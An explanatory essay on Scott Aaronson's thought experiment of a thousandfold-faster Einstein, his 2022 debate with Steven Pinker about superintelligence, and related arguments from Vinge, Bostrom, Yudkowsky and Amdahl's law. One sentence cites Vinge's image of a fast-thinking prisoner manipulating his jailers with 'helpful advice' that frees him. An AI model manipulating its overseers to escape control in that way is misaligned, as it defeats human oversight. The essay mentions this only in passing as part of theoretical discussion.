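# A thousandfold faster Einstein: the thought experiment and whether current AI is heading toward it

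## What is the sped-up Einstein, and what was it meant to show?

The sped-up Einstein is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI) that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known mainly for his work on quantum computing, proposed in June 2022 in a public debate with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Aaronson asked readers to picture an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation, but thinks a thousand times faster. He thought almost anyone would call that AI superintelligent, so the word "superintelligence" (a mind far beyond the best humans at almost all intellectual work) must mean something. Whether engineers can ever build such a mind is a separate question. Pinker replied that speed is not intelligence, that a thousandfold faster scientist would not make science a thousand times faster, and that current AI "is not even taking us in that direction".

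The debate grew out of an email argument about OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The participants included Pinker, Aaronson, the blogger Scott Alexander, and two persistent critics of such systems, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis. They were discussing whether ever larger versions of the model would end up doing all the intellectual work that humans do. Pinker wrote out his view in an essay. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), a post on Aaronson's blog, contains that essay, Aaronson's response and Pinker's reply.

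### GPT-3 and some terms

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. It learns by guessing what comes next in a stretch of text, after which an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. It predicts text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. To write, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. After this initial training, developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Pinker put GPT-3's training text at half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, and pointed out that children get pretty good at language after three years.

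GPT-3 wrote fluent prose on almost any subject, but both camps admitted that it would also go along with any absurd premise a user gave it. In a follow-up post from July, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson (2022) reported quick progress in mathematics. Such models had made trivial arithmetic mistakes a few years earlier. By mid-2022 the best of them had pretty much mastered word problems up to high-school level, though they could not yet do well in elite contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad.

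One reader of the July post tried two puzzles on GPT-3. Jörg can only count to four, and someone puts five balls in front of him, one by one; how many will he say there are? GPT-3 answered four, which is sensible. In the other puzzle Jörg watches two balls and then three go into a basket, and fails to see someone take one out. How many does he think are inside? The answer is five, and GPT-3 gave two. Pinker remarked that nobody was using the thing to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could spoof one. (OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later.)

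GPT-3 lacked two features of later systems, reasoning training and the ability to work as an agent. Reasoning training is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. The model writes out its thinking on a problem with a checkable answer, and training strengthens whatever led to a right answer. Developers adopted it widely from late 2024. An agent is a language model that works in steps toward a goal. For example, it might run code and use the result to choose its next step.

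Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, but definitions vary widely. In a comment on Aaronson's June post, the computer scientist Boaz Barak suggested defining it more practically as a system that would make an above-average worker in 80% of professions, starting with those that people can do remotely. The debate began with Pinker's view that the whole concept was confused.

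### An example in place of a definition

Pinker opened by separating two questions: whether the human mind works like GPT-3, and whether making such models bigger will "get us to" AGI. He was confident that the answer to the first was no. The second seemed ill-conceived to him, because he held that "general intelligence" has no meaning. The descriptions of it he had seen were either circular ("smarter than humans in every way", which leaves "smarter" unexplained) or mystical, treating it as a kind of omniscience.

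Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A strategy can therefore be called intelligent only relative to a goal, which has to come from outside the system. The same basketball strategy is intelligent for a player who wants to win and stupid for one who wants to throw the game. Intelligence also depends on the environment, and no physical system knows all the laws of the world it inhabits. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected "just better and better gadgets", with no wonder algorithm or superintelligence.

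Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, let alone of superintelligence. He instead offered a proof of principle, which goes roughly as follows. Suppose that thinking is a kind of computation, as the computational theory of mind holds. Then a neuron-by-neuron simulation of Einstein's brain would think Einstein's thoughts, and a faster machine could run that simulation faster. A thousandfold faster Einstein is therefore possible in principle, and if people would agree to call it superintelligent, then so is superintelligence.

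Aaronson argued that our ignorance of the detailed structure of Einstein's brain doesn't affect what is possible. Because the simulated Einstein would need surroundings, Aaronson gave him a comfortable simulated study and let him talk to human physicists and propose experiments to them. He then added AI versions of John von Neumann, Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Steven Pinker, all running at the same speed and able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He asked whether these minds wouldn't soon be the predominant intellectual force on earth, leaving humans little to do except understand and carry out their ideas.

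Aaronson used a simulated brain only because the brain is the one design for a genius already known to work. He did not mean the thought experiment as a forecast. He expected real AI to take some inspiration from nature and depart from it whenever convenient, as aircraft designers did with birds.

### The arithmetic

At a thousandfold speed-up, an hour of ordinary thinking takes 3.6 seconds and a year takes eight and three quarter hours. Einstein realized in November 1907 that a person in free fall feels no weight, which led him to the equivalence principle that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable over a small region. In November 1915 he presented the field equations of general relativity, which describe how matter and energy curve space and time. Sped up a thousandfold, those eight years would take just under three days.

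Aaronson's own figures were looser. He supposed that the AI, given all the information about physics that Einstein had in 1904, would discover special relativity, the 1905 theory of space and time for bodies in uniform motion, "in a few hours", and general relativity "a few days later". These figures roughly fit a thousandfold speedup. Einstein's paper on special relativity reached the journal at the end of June 1905, six months into the year, which becomes a little over four hours at the faster rate. General relativity followed in November 1915, and the ten years and five months between them shrink to not quite four days.

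The calculation counts all of Einstein's calendar time as thinking time, but he also slept and, until 1909, worked full-time at the Swiss patent office. A simulated Einstein could skip both. But Einstein also spent part of those years in exchanges with colleagues, who would not have sped up with him. Even Ernest Davis, who thought the example proved very little, accepted the basic figures. In a comment under Aaronson's post, he allowed that a thousandfold Einstein might have produced the great papers of 1905 within a day and general relativity within a week, leaving aside the people he had to talk to.

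Davis questioned how much more would have come afterwards. One calendar year at this speed holds a thousand years of subjective time, or time as the thinker experiences it, and Aaronson's claim depends on the value of that millennium "in peak mental condition". Waits are also a thousand times longer. If a human physicist takes a minute to answer a question, the simulated Einstein waits nearly seventeen hours, and if the answer comes the next day, he waits two years and nine months. He would wait a thousand years for the result of an experiment that takes one year to run.

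### Earlier fast minds

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His definition leaves open whether the machine would surpass people by thinking faster or by thinking better.

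*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) distinguishes two kinds of superhuman intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called a mind like ours running faster "weak superhumanity". He thought even this could be dangerous, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would, over some years of his own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. But he considered "strong superhumanity" profoundly different. To illustrate, he asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to get through a thousand years of thinking, would ever arrive at a single human insight. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence was based on the weak kind. Vinge also said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

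The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises three kinds of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is strongest on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence does intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans do things that other animals cannot. The guide compares these to a baker getting better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

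Bostrom's example of the speed form was a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. In the passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces, the emulation runs at ten thousand times human speed, reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend drops a teacup, it watches the cup sink toward the carpet for hours. At Aaronson's more modest thousandfold the cup would land in seven or eight minutes. (Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulated minds, has a name for a mind at exactly this speed, the "kilo-em".)

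In Bostrom's scheme, the lone sped-up Einstein is a speed superintelligence, and Einstein with von Neumann, Austen and their thousands of copies is also a collective one. Aaronson deliberately did not assume a quality of thought beyond Einstein's, where quality means how good the ideas are rather than how many come per hour, because he did not want to posit anything that might turn out to be impossible. That left his example open to the question Vinge had asked about the dog.

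### Pinker's four objections

Pinker thanked Aaronson in his reply, then suggested that Aaronson had brought in Einstein to put off defining superintelligence. The reply contains four objections.

1. **Wrong direction.** Current AI is not on the way to an Einstein, because nobody is reconstructing the wiring of his brain, and because training a network on billions of solved physics problems in the hope that it soaks up the patterns is nothing like how Einstein thought, which was by visualising physical scenes and manipulating equations.
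2. **Intelligence as a set of mechanisms.** Intelligence is a collection of mechanisms that do particular things in particular ways, and Einstein did not simply have a lot of some general quantity, so running him faster would not give what anyone would call superintelligence.
3. **Exponential search.** The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold faster search barely helps, and what counts is the quality of mind that knows where to look.
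4. **The pace of experiment.** Particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials deliver their data at a rate set by the world, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold.

To support the point about mechanisms, Pinker observed that Einstein was not a genius in many areas. He was wrong about quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he held that only a world government could prevent humanity's self-destruction. To achieve world peace, Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States, while it alone had nuclear weapons, threaten the Soviet Union with them unless it submitted to world government. Pinker asked whether a machine that gave such advice in nanoseconds would count as superintelligent.

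If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of candidate theories, a search that runs a thousand times faster can cover theories only about ten bits more complex in the same time, because a thousand is roughly two to the power of ten. If the true theory is hundreds of bits beyond the slower search's reach, that gain is negligible.

Aaronson answered this objection in the first comment under the post, calling it a "switcheroo" because the thought experiment first assumed an AI as talented as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the space of theories, and then sped it up. He conceded more about the lone genius. He told Davis that the example "might have been unfortunate" if it led people to think he believed in the unlimited power of one mind working in isolation, since a whole community of great thinkers could run just as fast. A few days later, the physics blog 4gravitons (2022) also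 replaced the lone genius with a community, arguing that a century of physicist-years found the Standard Model of particle physics, which a century of Einstein-years would not have.

Pinker also objected that AI was heading in the wrong direction, and he was right that nobody was reverse-engineering Einstein. Aaronson had said so himself, and his proof of principle did not require anyone to do it. The objection doesn't undermine the claim that superintelligence is possible. It does bear on whether the AI people are actually building will become superintelligent, but Aaronson had not promised that it would.

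### The second round

In July the argument moved to IQ. Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, had noticed an apparent tension in Pinker's position. He had long defended the existence of *g*, the "general factor" inferred from the fact that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on the others. If *g* is real and even correlates with brain features such as cortical thickness, why should it make no sense to imagine more of it than any human has had?

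In a reply that Aaronson posted in full, Pinker argued that *g* measures differences among people, within the narrow range that people occupy, and explains little about how thinking works. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with stronger engines may well tend to have better sound systems, but an engineer can't learn how engines work from that correlation, and nobody could design a "supervehicle" by extending the scale. He added that if extremely high test scores were enough, superintelligence would have existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any human.

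Pinker's best-known comparison is between "superintelligence" and "superpower". Anyone can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength combined, and would recognise Superman on meeting him. But that doesn't mean a single advanced physiology could produce all those abilities, or that larger doses of steroids, which do increase strength, would lead to it. People will go on building machines that fly and machines that see X-rays with separate technologies, and Pinker expected the same of intelligent machines.

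For Aaronson, a concept is coherent if we could recognise an instance of it, and physically realisable if the world permits one. A perpetual motion machine is coherent but not realisable, whereas a square circle is not even coherent. So if Pinker now granted that people would recognise a superintelligence, Aaronson argued, Pinker had moved a long way from calling the idea meaningless, and the remaining dispute was about what physics and engineering allow. On that question, Aaronson pointed to human evolution. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a tight energy budget all limited the size of the brain, and nothing in our ancestors' lives rewarded skill at algebraic number theory. He saw no reason to suppose that the result is anywhere near the limit of what is possible.

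Pinker rejected the test of recognition, writing that one could just as well claim to know a square circle on sight, by its four equal sides and its points all equally far from the centre. He called "superintelligence" incoherent because he thought the word picks out no single phenomenon and is a projection of unconstrained imagination. He also pointed out that the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners people predicted in the 1960s never came, though no law of physics forbids them, because they would be formidably difficult to make for a dubious benefit. Driving, which has a simple goal and three degrees of freedom, had already taken engineers years longer than he would have guessed. Aaronson replied by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears of one device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and simulating physics, and asks what could possibly tie such different abilities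 together. That scepticism would have been sound practical advice to engineers with a long way to go, but wrong as an argument that the digital computer made no sense.

Aaronson has the stronger argument on whether the idea is coherent. A thing that people could recognise and that breaks no law of physics is not meaningless, and Pinker's vacuum cleaner is an argument about cost and difficulty. But Pinker's doubt can be restated as a prediction that progress will come one gadget at a time, with no common ability behind the gadgets. Aaronson thought there was already some evidence against this. Language models had learned arithmetic, then word problems, then high-school mathematics, in the same order as human pupils do. He asked whether that wasn't a bizarre coincidence if there is no such thing as general mathematical ability.

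### Aaronson's list for 2030

By Aaronson's own account the thought experiment left the engineering question wide open. He wrote in June that one could consistently accept the sped-up Einstein as superintelligent and also regard it as an amusing fantasy, unlikely for millennia, toward which all the progress in AI so far had covered 0%, or perhaps 0.00001%, of the distance. The good news, as he saw it, was that time would tell, which it seldom does in philosophy. By the end of the decade people would know vastly more, because they would find out whether larger and better language models could

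- form a working picture of the world and of their own nature,
- turn down absurd premises and stop contradicting themselves,
- or even produce original proofs in mathematics and new hypotheses in science.

He attached no probabilities to these, and he did not say that a model managing all of them would be a superintelligence. In a later comment to Davis, he described what was coming as a huge uncontrolled experiment in which civilisation massively increases narrow problem-solving ability and leaves everything else much as it was. He wrote that the new thinking machines might churn uselessly for lack of material from the physical world, or might change that world just by thinking new thoughts. He proposed that they all return to the question in a decade, "if not sooner".

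## Is a faster mind a more intelligent one?

Aaronson's proof of principle depends on people agreeing that Einstein, run a thousand times faster, would count as superintelligent. Pinker disagreed, because "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", including world politics. He kept to this view in the podcaster Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, where he again called intelligence a gadget that can solve certain problems in certain environments and maybe not others.

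### Must it be good at everything?

Several readers of the June post thought this missed the point. Mateus Araújo granted that Einstein was no great politician and had wasted decades on a hopeless alternative to quantum mechanics, but said that nobody requires a superintelligence to be perfect in all fields. He would be satisfied with one that came up with relativity in a couple of hours. Joshua Zelinsky added that an AI doesn't need to write novels or judge politics to have serious effects on the world. A commenter called fred said Einstein was narrow because he was mortal, and no human has time to revolutionise physics, politics, music and poker.

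Araújo's reply works if the question is how much a fast Einstein would matter. It works less well if the question is what to call him. Superintelligence is supposed to cover almost all intellectual work, and a machine that did only physics, however well, would be closer to one of Pinker's better and better gadgets. Aaronson had covered himself by adding von Neumann, Austen and the others, but then the breadth comes from the choice of minds and owes nothing to their speed. In fred's version speed does do the work, because a thousand subjective years leave room for a second career and a third. Yet Einstein wrote and spoke about politics for much of his life, so lack of time can't be the whole reason why he was no Einstein at it. (One commenter, Ken, thought Pinker had picked a bad example. As long as rival nations hold nuclear weapons, he argued, a war will come sooner or later, and Einstein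 had simply stated the obvious conclusion.)

Quantum physics is also an odd weakness to pick, because Einstein was far ahead of his colleagues in it at 26, though he later ended up on the losing side of debates about it. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, retells how he proposed in 1905 that light comes in packets of energy (quanta), an idea that physicists rejected almost unanimously. Robert Millikan later confirmed Einstein's predictions about how light knocks electrons out of metal, but still insisted that the idea had no theoretical basis.

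### A mediocre physicist and a dog

Ernest Davis made a more damaging argument in the comments under Aaronson's post. He imagined a stick-in-the-mud scientist of 1910, of whom there were quite a few, who rejected special relativity, atoms, the kinetic theory of heat and Darwinian evolution. Sped up a thousandfold, this man would presumably produce thousands of mediocre papers and no great breakthrough. Yet, Davis argued, it doesn't seem right to say that Einstein or Planck was a thousand times more intelligent than this man, who might have done just as well on an IQ test. Davis concluded that speed has little to do with genius, and that Aaronson's intuition about the fast Einstein was therefore wrong.

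Davis is surely right that speed does not turn a mediocre physicist into a great one. Einstein's own career supports this, since in 1905 he worked full-time at the patent office and presumably had fewer hours for physics than the professors he overtook. But speeding up Einstein could still achieve a lot, because Aaronson began with someone who already had the talent. Davis's example does show that a fast Einstein would be impressive mostly because he is Einstein, while the thousandfold speedup determines how soon we get his results.

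Another commenter, Douglas Knight, asked why one shouldn't say that Planck was worth a thousand ordinary physicists, and recalled that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had put the figure at ten thousand. Such figures are harmless as a measure of esteem, but taken literally they imply that enough ordinary physicists, or one with enough time, would match Planck, which Davis's example makes hard to believe.

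Vinge's dog is an extreme case of the same problem. The physicist of 1910 has all the mental equipment for relativity but refuses to use it, whereas the dog cannot represent the idea at all. Vinge allowed that a dog's mind might do better if somebody cleverly rewired it before running it fast, but in saying so he conceded that the improvement would come from the rewiring.

Humans might be in the dog's position with respect to some ideas. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) discusses the opposite view, which he found in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*. According to the novel's "General Intelligence Theorem", a mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. If that were true, minds would have little left to gain except speed. The obvious inspiration is the result from computer science that a universal computer can simulate any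 other, given enough time and memory.

Yudkowsky argues that simulating a mind is not the same as understanding what it understands. Someone who could never learn linear algebra could, if immortal and never bored, in principle simulate John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person still would not. An immortal mouse would be in the same position. Yudkowsky doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important threshold, though he admits that humans seem able to understand every future technology we can now imagine. He rightly doesn't consider this strong evidence, since we could hardly imagine the exceptions.

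### Searching for theories

Pinker's objection about exponential search gives a reason why speed should count for so little. Suppose a theory's complexity is the length of its shortest description in bits (binary digits). Each extra bit doubles the number of candidate theories. Someone who tries them all, shortest first, and works a thousand times faster will therefore reach theories only about ten bits more complex in the same time (log₂ 1,000 is 9.97), however far they had already got.

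Suppose a physicist tests one theory every minute, starting with the shortest, without sleep for forty years. He gets through 21 million theories, enough to finish all those up to 23 bits long. A letter of the alphabet carries nearly five bits, so the longest of these theories would fit in just under five letters. A physicist a thousand times faster would finish those up to 33 bits, or about two letters more. One commenter, John Lawrence Aspden, objected that a thousandfold speed-up would make the search run a thousand times faster. That is true, but a search that needs 10^30 years would still take 10^27, which is far too long to be useful.

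By this calculation, no human could have thought fast enough to find Newton's law of gravitation, which takes more than five letters to write down. Physicists do find theories, so they can't be searching this way. Aaronson's "switcheroo" reply relies on this. The simulated Einstein has whatever shortcuts the real one had, and also thinks faster.

Shortcuts can make a speed-up more useful. Suppose a good physicist's sense of what is promising lets him discard so many bad ideas that the work doubles with every ten bits of added complexity instead of every bit. A thousandfold speed-up then takes him about a hundred bits further instead of about ten.

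The change is greater still if he can build the theory in stages. Suppose a hundred-bit theory consists of ten pieces of ten bits each, and the physicist can tell when he has each piece right. He then has at most 1,024 candidates to try for each piece, or 10,240 in all, whereas a blind search has 2^100, a number with 31 digits. At one candidate a minute he finishes in about a week, and a thousandfold faster version finishes in ten minutes. A theory twice as long takes only twice the time, so the faster version can find a theory a thousand times as long in the same time. But this works only if he can test each piece, and in physics the test has often been a measurement, which even the fastest thinker may have to wait for.

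So Aaronson's reply establishes that a thousandfold Einstein would find in days what the real one found in years, since that follows from the set-up, but not how far Einstein's shortcuts would take him afterwards. A shortcut is a habit of looking in certain places, and the next theory may be somewhere else. Aaronson thought it possible that Einstein at his peak of 1905 to 1917, given a thousand years and all of modern knowledge, would not come up with much more than he historically did. But he considered this a radical position, not a reasonable default.

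Yudkowsky described what would happen if the radical position held for AI in general, and called this scenario the "intelligence fizzle". An AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself gets back only log(*w*). Engineers who build a von Neumann find that he does much less interesting work than the original, because the original and his contemporaries already made the easy discoveries. Millions of von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Yudkowsky's main evidence against this scenario is evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if each gain in thinking were exponentially harder to achieve than the last. He admits that this argument is badly oversimplified. It also concerns how hard it is to build better minds, so it isn't evidence about what a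 mind of fixed quality does with more time.

### The 76 Einstein-years

Einstein's own life is one piece of direct evidence on that question. Matt von Hippel, the physicist who writes 4gravitons, pointed out that although nobody can generate a thousand Einstein-years, we do have the 76 that Einstein lived. Einstein did his famous work in the first half of them. He then spent decades trying to find a unified theory of physics and, as far as von Hippel knew, made no useful progress. Von Hippel had never seen anyone cite Einstein's work from that period.

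Aaronson had specified a millennium "in peak mental condition", which would rule out the effects of age, but von Hippel doubts that age explains Einstein's later failure. He thinks that people overstate its effect and that, dementia aside, older physicists are not much worse at thinking than younger ones. His explanation is that genius isn't universal. Einstein had the right background and temperament for the problems he solved, and he was unusually ready to take other people's mathematics seriously as physics. Each success prepared him for the next, until that line of work stopped being useful. By then it was also what interested him most. Von Hippel suspects that for any genius given a thousand years, "the well would eventually run dry".

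Another reader of Aaronson's post had quoted Douglas Hofstadter making a similar point about composers in *Metamagical Themas*. Nobody thinks less of Mozart for being unable to break out of his own style and anticipate Chopin. We can recognise great composers because each is, in Hofstadter's phrase, caught in a rut.

Historians take Einstein's search for a unified theory more seriously than von Hippel does, without calling it a success. Einstein wanted a single theory covering gravitation and electromagnetism, in which particles would be special configurations of the field. *Hilbert's 'World Equations' and His Vision of a Unified Science* traces the dismissal of his three decades of work on the problem partly to his image of himself as a "lonesome outsider", and treats that work as no less of a challenge to historians than his early achievements. In *String theory, Einstein, and the identity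 of physics*, the historian Jeroen van Dongen (2021) finds that both sides invoke Einstein in the quarrel over string theory, a proposed unified theory that still lacks experimental support. The quarrel is about whether physics can advance by theory alone. Van Dongen points out that Einstein tested general relativity against the observed motion of Mercury while he was still developing it.

In *Einstein's Working Sheets and His Search For a Unified Field Theory*, the historian Tilman Sauer (2019) describes some 1,800 pages of Einstein's calculations, almost all of them still unidentified, dating from about 1928 to his death in 1955. An Einstein working a thousand times faster would have filled them in about ten days.

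Sauer also reconstructs one round of the search. In January 1923, on a steamer home from Japan, Einstein had a new idea for bringing electromagnetism into general relativity and wrote a paper on it, dated 9 January. On the 13th he noted in his diary that he had "discovered fly in my electricity ointment". He filled twenty pages with calculations, found what he believed was a way round the flaw, finished a new version on the 22nd and posted it from Suez to Max Planck in Berlin. Those thirteen days would have taken the fast Einstein nineteen minutes. Sauer calls the episode an early example of a pattern Einstein repeated many times, in which he had an idea, found a flaw and revised it. Speed would have shortened every round, but the real Einstein went through a great many rounds without finding the theory he wanted.

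Von Hippel credits Einstein with challenges that deepened our understanding of quantum mechanics, but places his search for a unified theory after them. In fact the two overlapped, since the most important challenge appeared in 1935, when Einstein was 56 and had been pursuing a unified theory for more than a decade. With Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, he considered two particles that interact and then fly apart. By measuring the position of one, a physicist can predict the position of the other without touching it, and can do the same with momentum. The three physicists argued that the distant particle must therefore have had a definite position and a definite momentum all along. Because quantum mechanics does not assign it both, they concluded that the theory was incomplete.

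Physicists now call the link between such particles entanglement, a word Erwin Schrödinger introduced the same year in response to the paper. Entanglement is the basis of much of quantum computing, Aaronson's field, and the paper is among Einstein's most cited. His other lasting work from those years includes a 1936 calculation of how a star's gravity can act as a lens, an effect astronomers now observe routinely. Sauer notes, however, that Einstein had done equivalent calculations more than twenty years earlier and left them in a notebook.

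The later history of the 1935 argument supports Davis and von Hippel more than Aaronson. In 1964 John Bell proved that any theory of the kind Einstein wanted, in which separated particles have definite properties and cannot influence each other instantly, must obey a limit that quantum mechanics predicts nature will break. Experiments have since shown that nature does break it. Bell's proof takes a few pages and needed no new data, though it built on ideas that David Bohm published in the early 1950s. Einstein lived for twenty years after posing the puzzle and did not find the proof. He was not looking for a proof that he was wrong, and there is no reason to suppose that he would have started looking if he had had twenty thousand years.

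Von Hippel then conceded that none of this matters for Aaronson's argument. One could instead simulate a population of scientists that produces new geniuses over time. This would need far more computation and be harder to build, but it would still show that superintelligence is possible, which was the only aim. At a thousandfold speed, the population would get through a century of physics in about five weeks, except where it had to wait for experiments. But the example would no longer be a single faster mind, because a population can replace its members and their fixed ideas in a way that a lone Einstein cannot. Aaronson had said that his AI "never gets old". Max Planck held that new truths win because their opponents die, and on that view it is no advantage for a physicist never to age.

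### More time, more people or more talent

If a population is what works, it may still need speed as well as numbers. Yudkowsky's discussion of the returns on speed suggests that time gives something that extra people do not. He treats time as a resource and calls it "serial causal depth", meaning the number of events that can happen one after another, each depending on the last. For example, nobody could invent the transistor before somebody had discovered electricity and told them about it. Adding people does not remove the need for such steps to happen in order. If humans had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the longest possible conversation would have been about a trillion remarks. An ordinary processor of 2013 performed a hundred times as many steps in a day, although each step was much simpler than a remark.

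Yudkowsky thinks an extra decade does more for science than extra scientists do. He saw no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of researchers. He admits that this is his own impression of fields he mostly knows from a distance, and he doesn't know whether the cause is harder problems, steps that must happen in order, or bad institutions.

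His best illustration is a chess game. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a team called "the World". More than fifty thousand people took part at least once, and about five thousand voted on a typical move, guided by several strong young players. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov still won in sixty-two moves. It later emerged that he had been reading the team's forum, so the result is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems. The human players could not copy Kasparov's skill to each other, as AI systems might.

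Even so, Yudkowsky does not expect AI to surpass humans through faster hardware. As a teenager, he asked what would happen once computers that doubled in speed every eighteen months were doing the research. By 2013 he had decided that better algorithms would matter more. He guessed that the sixteen years over which he changed his mind contained perhaps twenty days of sequential thought. If Einstein's years were similar, a mind that never slept or lost its train of thought would finish well ahead of him even if it thought at ordinary human speed.

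The LessWrong post argues that a little more talent can achieve what much more time cannot. It claims that Einstein's brain was slightly better at seeing deep connections than other physics professors' brains, without needing three times as much training, and that this let him get further than the rest of theoretical physics combined. If the same holds for machines, an AI near Einstein's level might leap ahead after a modest improvement. Yudkowsky's older essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on Read the Sequences, provides the background to this idea. It places the village idiot and Einstein very close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees and extends far beyond both of them, and says their brains have the same parts with only minor differences. When Yudkowsky showed a diagram of this scale at a conference in 2006, Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far off to the right.

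Commenters on LessWrong found weak points in the argument. Einstein may have achieved so much because he was slightly ahead of everyone else when several discoveries were within reach, and so made all of them first. In that case, his achievements would not tell us about his absolute ability. One commenter asked why there have been so few Einsteins since, with far more people trying, if small differences at the top reliably bring such leaps. Another noted that von Neumann apparently envied Einstein's physical intuition while Einstein lacked von Neumann's mathematics, which suggests that their minds were suited to different things rather than differing in degree on one scale. These objections cast some doubt on the prediction about AI, but they do not support the case for speed, because on each account something other than hours of work set Einstein apart.

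### What speed can stand in for

Speed helps most in work where each step builds on the last and the thinker can check it unaided. Yudkowsky's example is pure mathematics, where researchers were limited almost entirely by their own thinking. Einstein's search for his mistake was this sort of work, since he needed only paper to find it. But he could not find out just by rechecking his equations whether anything like them described nature.

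A fast thinker can also make up for some lack of talent if somebody can easily tell good ideas from bad. Suppose that one in ten thousand of the mediocre physicist's papers contained something important. He would be a valuable colleague if a reliable judge could pick it out, but otherwise his papers would mostly waste other people's time. He can't be his own judge, because someone who rejects atoms will throw out the paper that needs them. One of Aaronson's readers, James Cross, asked how an AI would know that it had discovered relativity and not move on to something else. Aaronson replied, "How did Einstein know?" A simulation of Einstein's brain would inherit whatever ability let him recognize the discovery, but running a mind faster would not give it that ability if it lacked it.

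In July Aaronson himself told Pinker that by superintelligence he meant a mind as far beyond von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person, not one with "mere memory or calculation speed". The sped-up Einstein does not fit that description on his first day, because the original Einstein could have had every one of his thoughts. He could come to fit it later, if a thousand years of such thoughts built up into an understanding that nobody could reach in a lifetime. Einstein's last thirty years suggest that one mind working alone might not reach such an understanding, even with that much time.

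## How much faster would physics go?

Pinker's last objection was that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold", because experiments are limited by the speed of physical processes. This is almost certainly true as stated, and Aaronson never denied it. How far short of a thousandfold the speedup would fall depends on how much of physics consists of thinking, and on whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

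### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a job soon stops helping, because the other parts come to take nearly all the time. Amdahl's law puts a number on this. Let p be the share of a research project that consists of thinking, and let the remaining 1 − p be everything else, such as building apparatus and collecting data. If thinking becomes a thousand times faster, a project that used to take one year takes (1 − p) + p/1000 of a year. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

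S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/1000)

| Share of the work that is thinking (p) | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

If thinking is half the work, an Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster would only double the pace, and one who thinks ten times faster would do nearly as well. To get even half of the thousandfold speedup, thinking must be 99.9% of the work, which leaves about two weeks of a forty-year career for everything else.

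Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point with a shopping trip in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The trip takes two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster. A vehicle a thousand times faster than the horse would make the trip just under three times faster.

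Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think the analogy understates the speedup. Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of the job is fixed, that the fast thinker has nothing else to do while he waits, and that an hour of thought can never save an hour in the laboratory. Those who expect more from fast minds dispute all three assumptions.

### Inventing relativity and confirming it

An Einstein who thought a thousand times faster would have experienced very long waits for evidence of general relativity. He completed the theory in November 1915. On 29 May 1919, British expeditions photographed stars near the eclipsed sun and found that its gravity bends their light about as much as he had predicted. Those three and a half years would have lasted about 3,500 years for him. In 1916 he predicted gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time, and the LIGO detectors in the United States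 first registered one in September 2015. That wait would have lasted 99,000 years for him.

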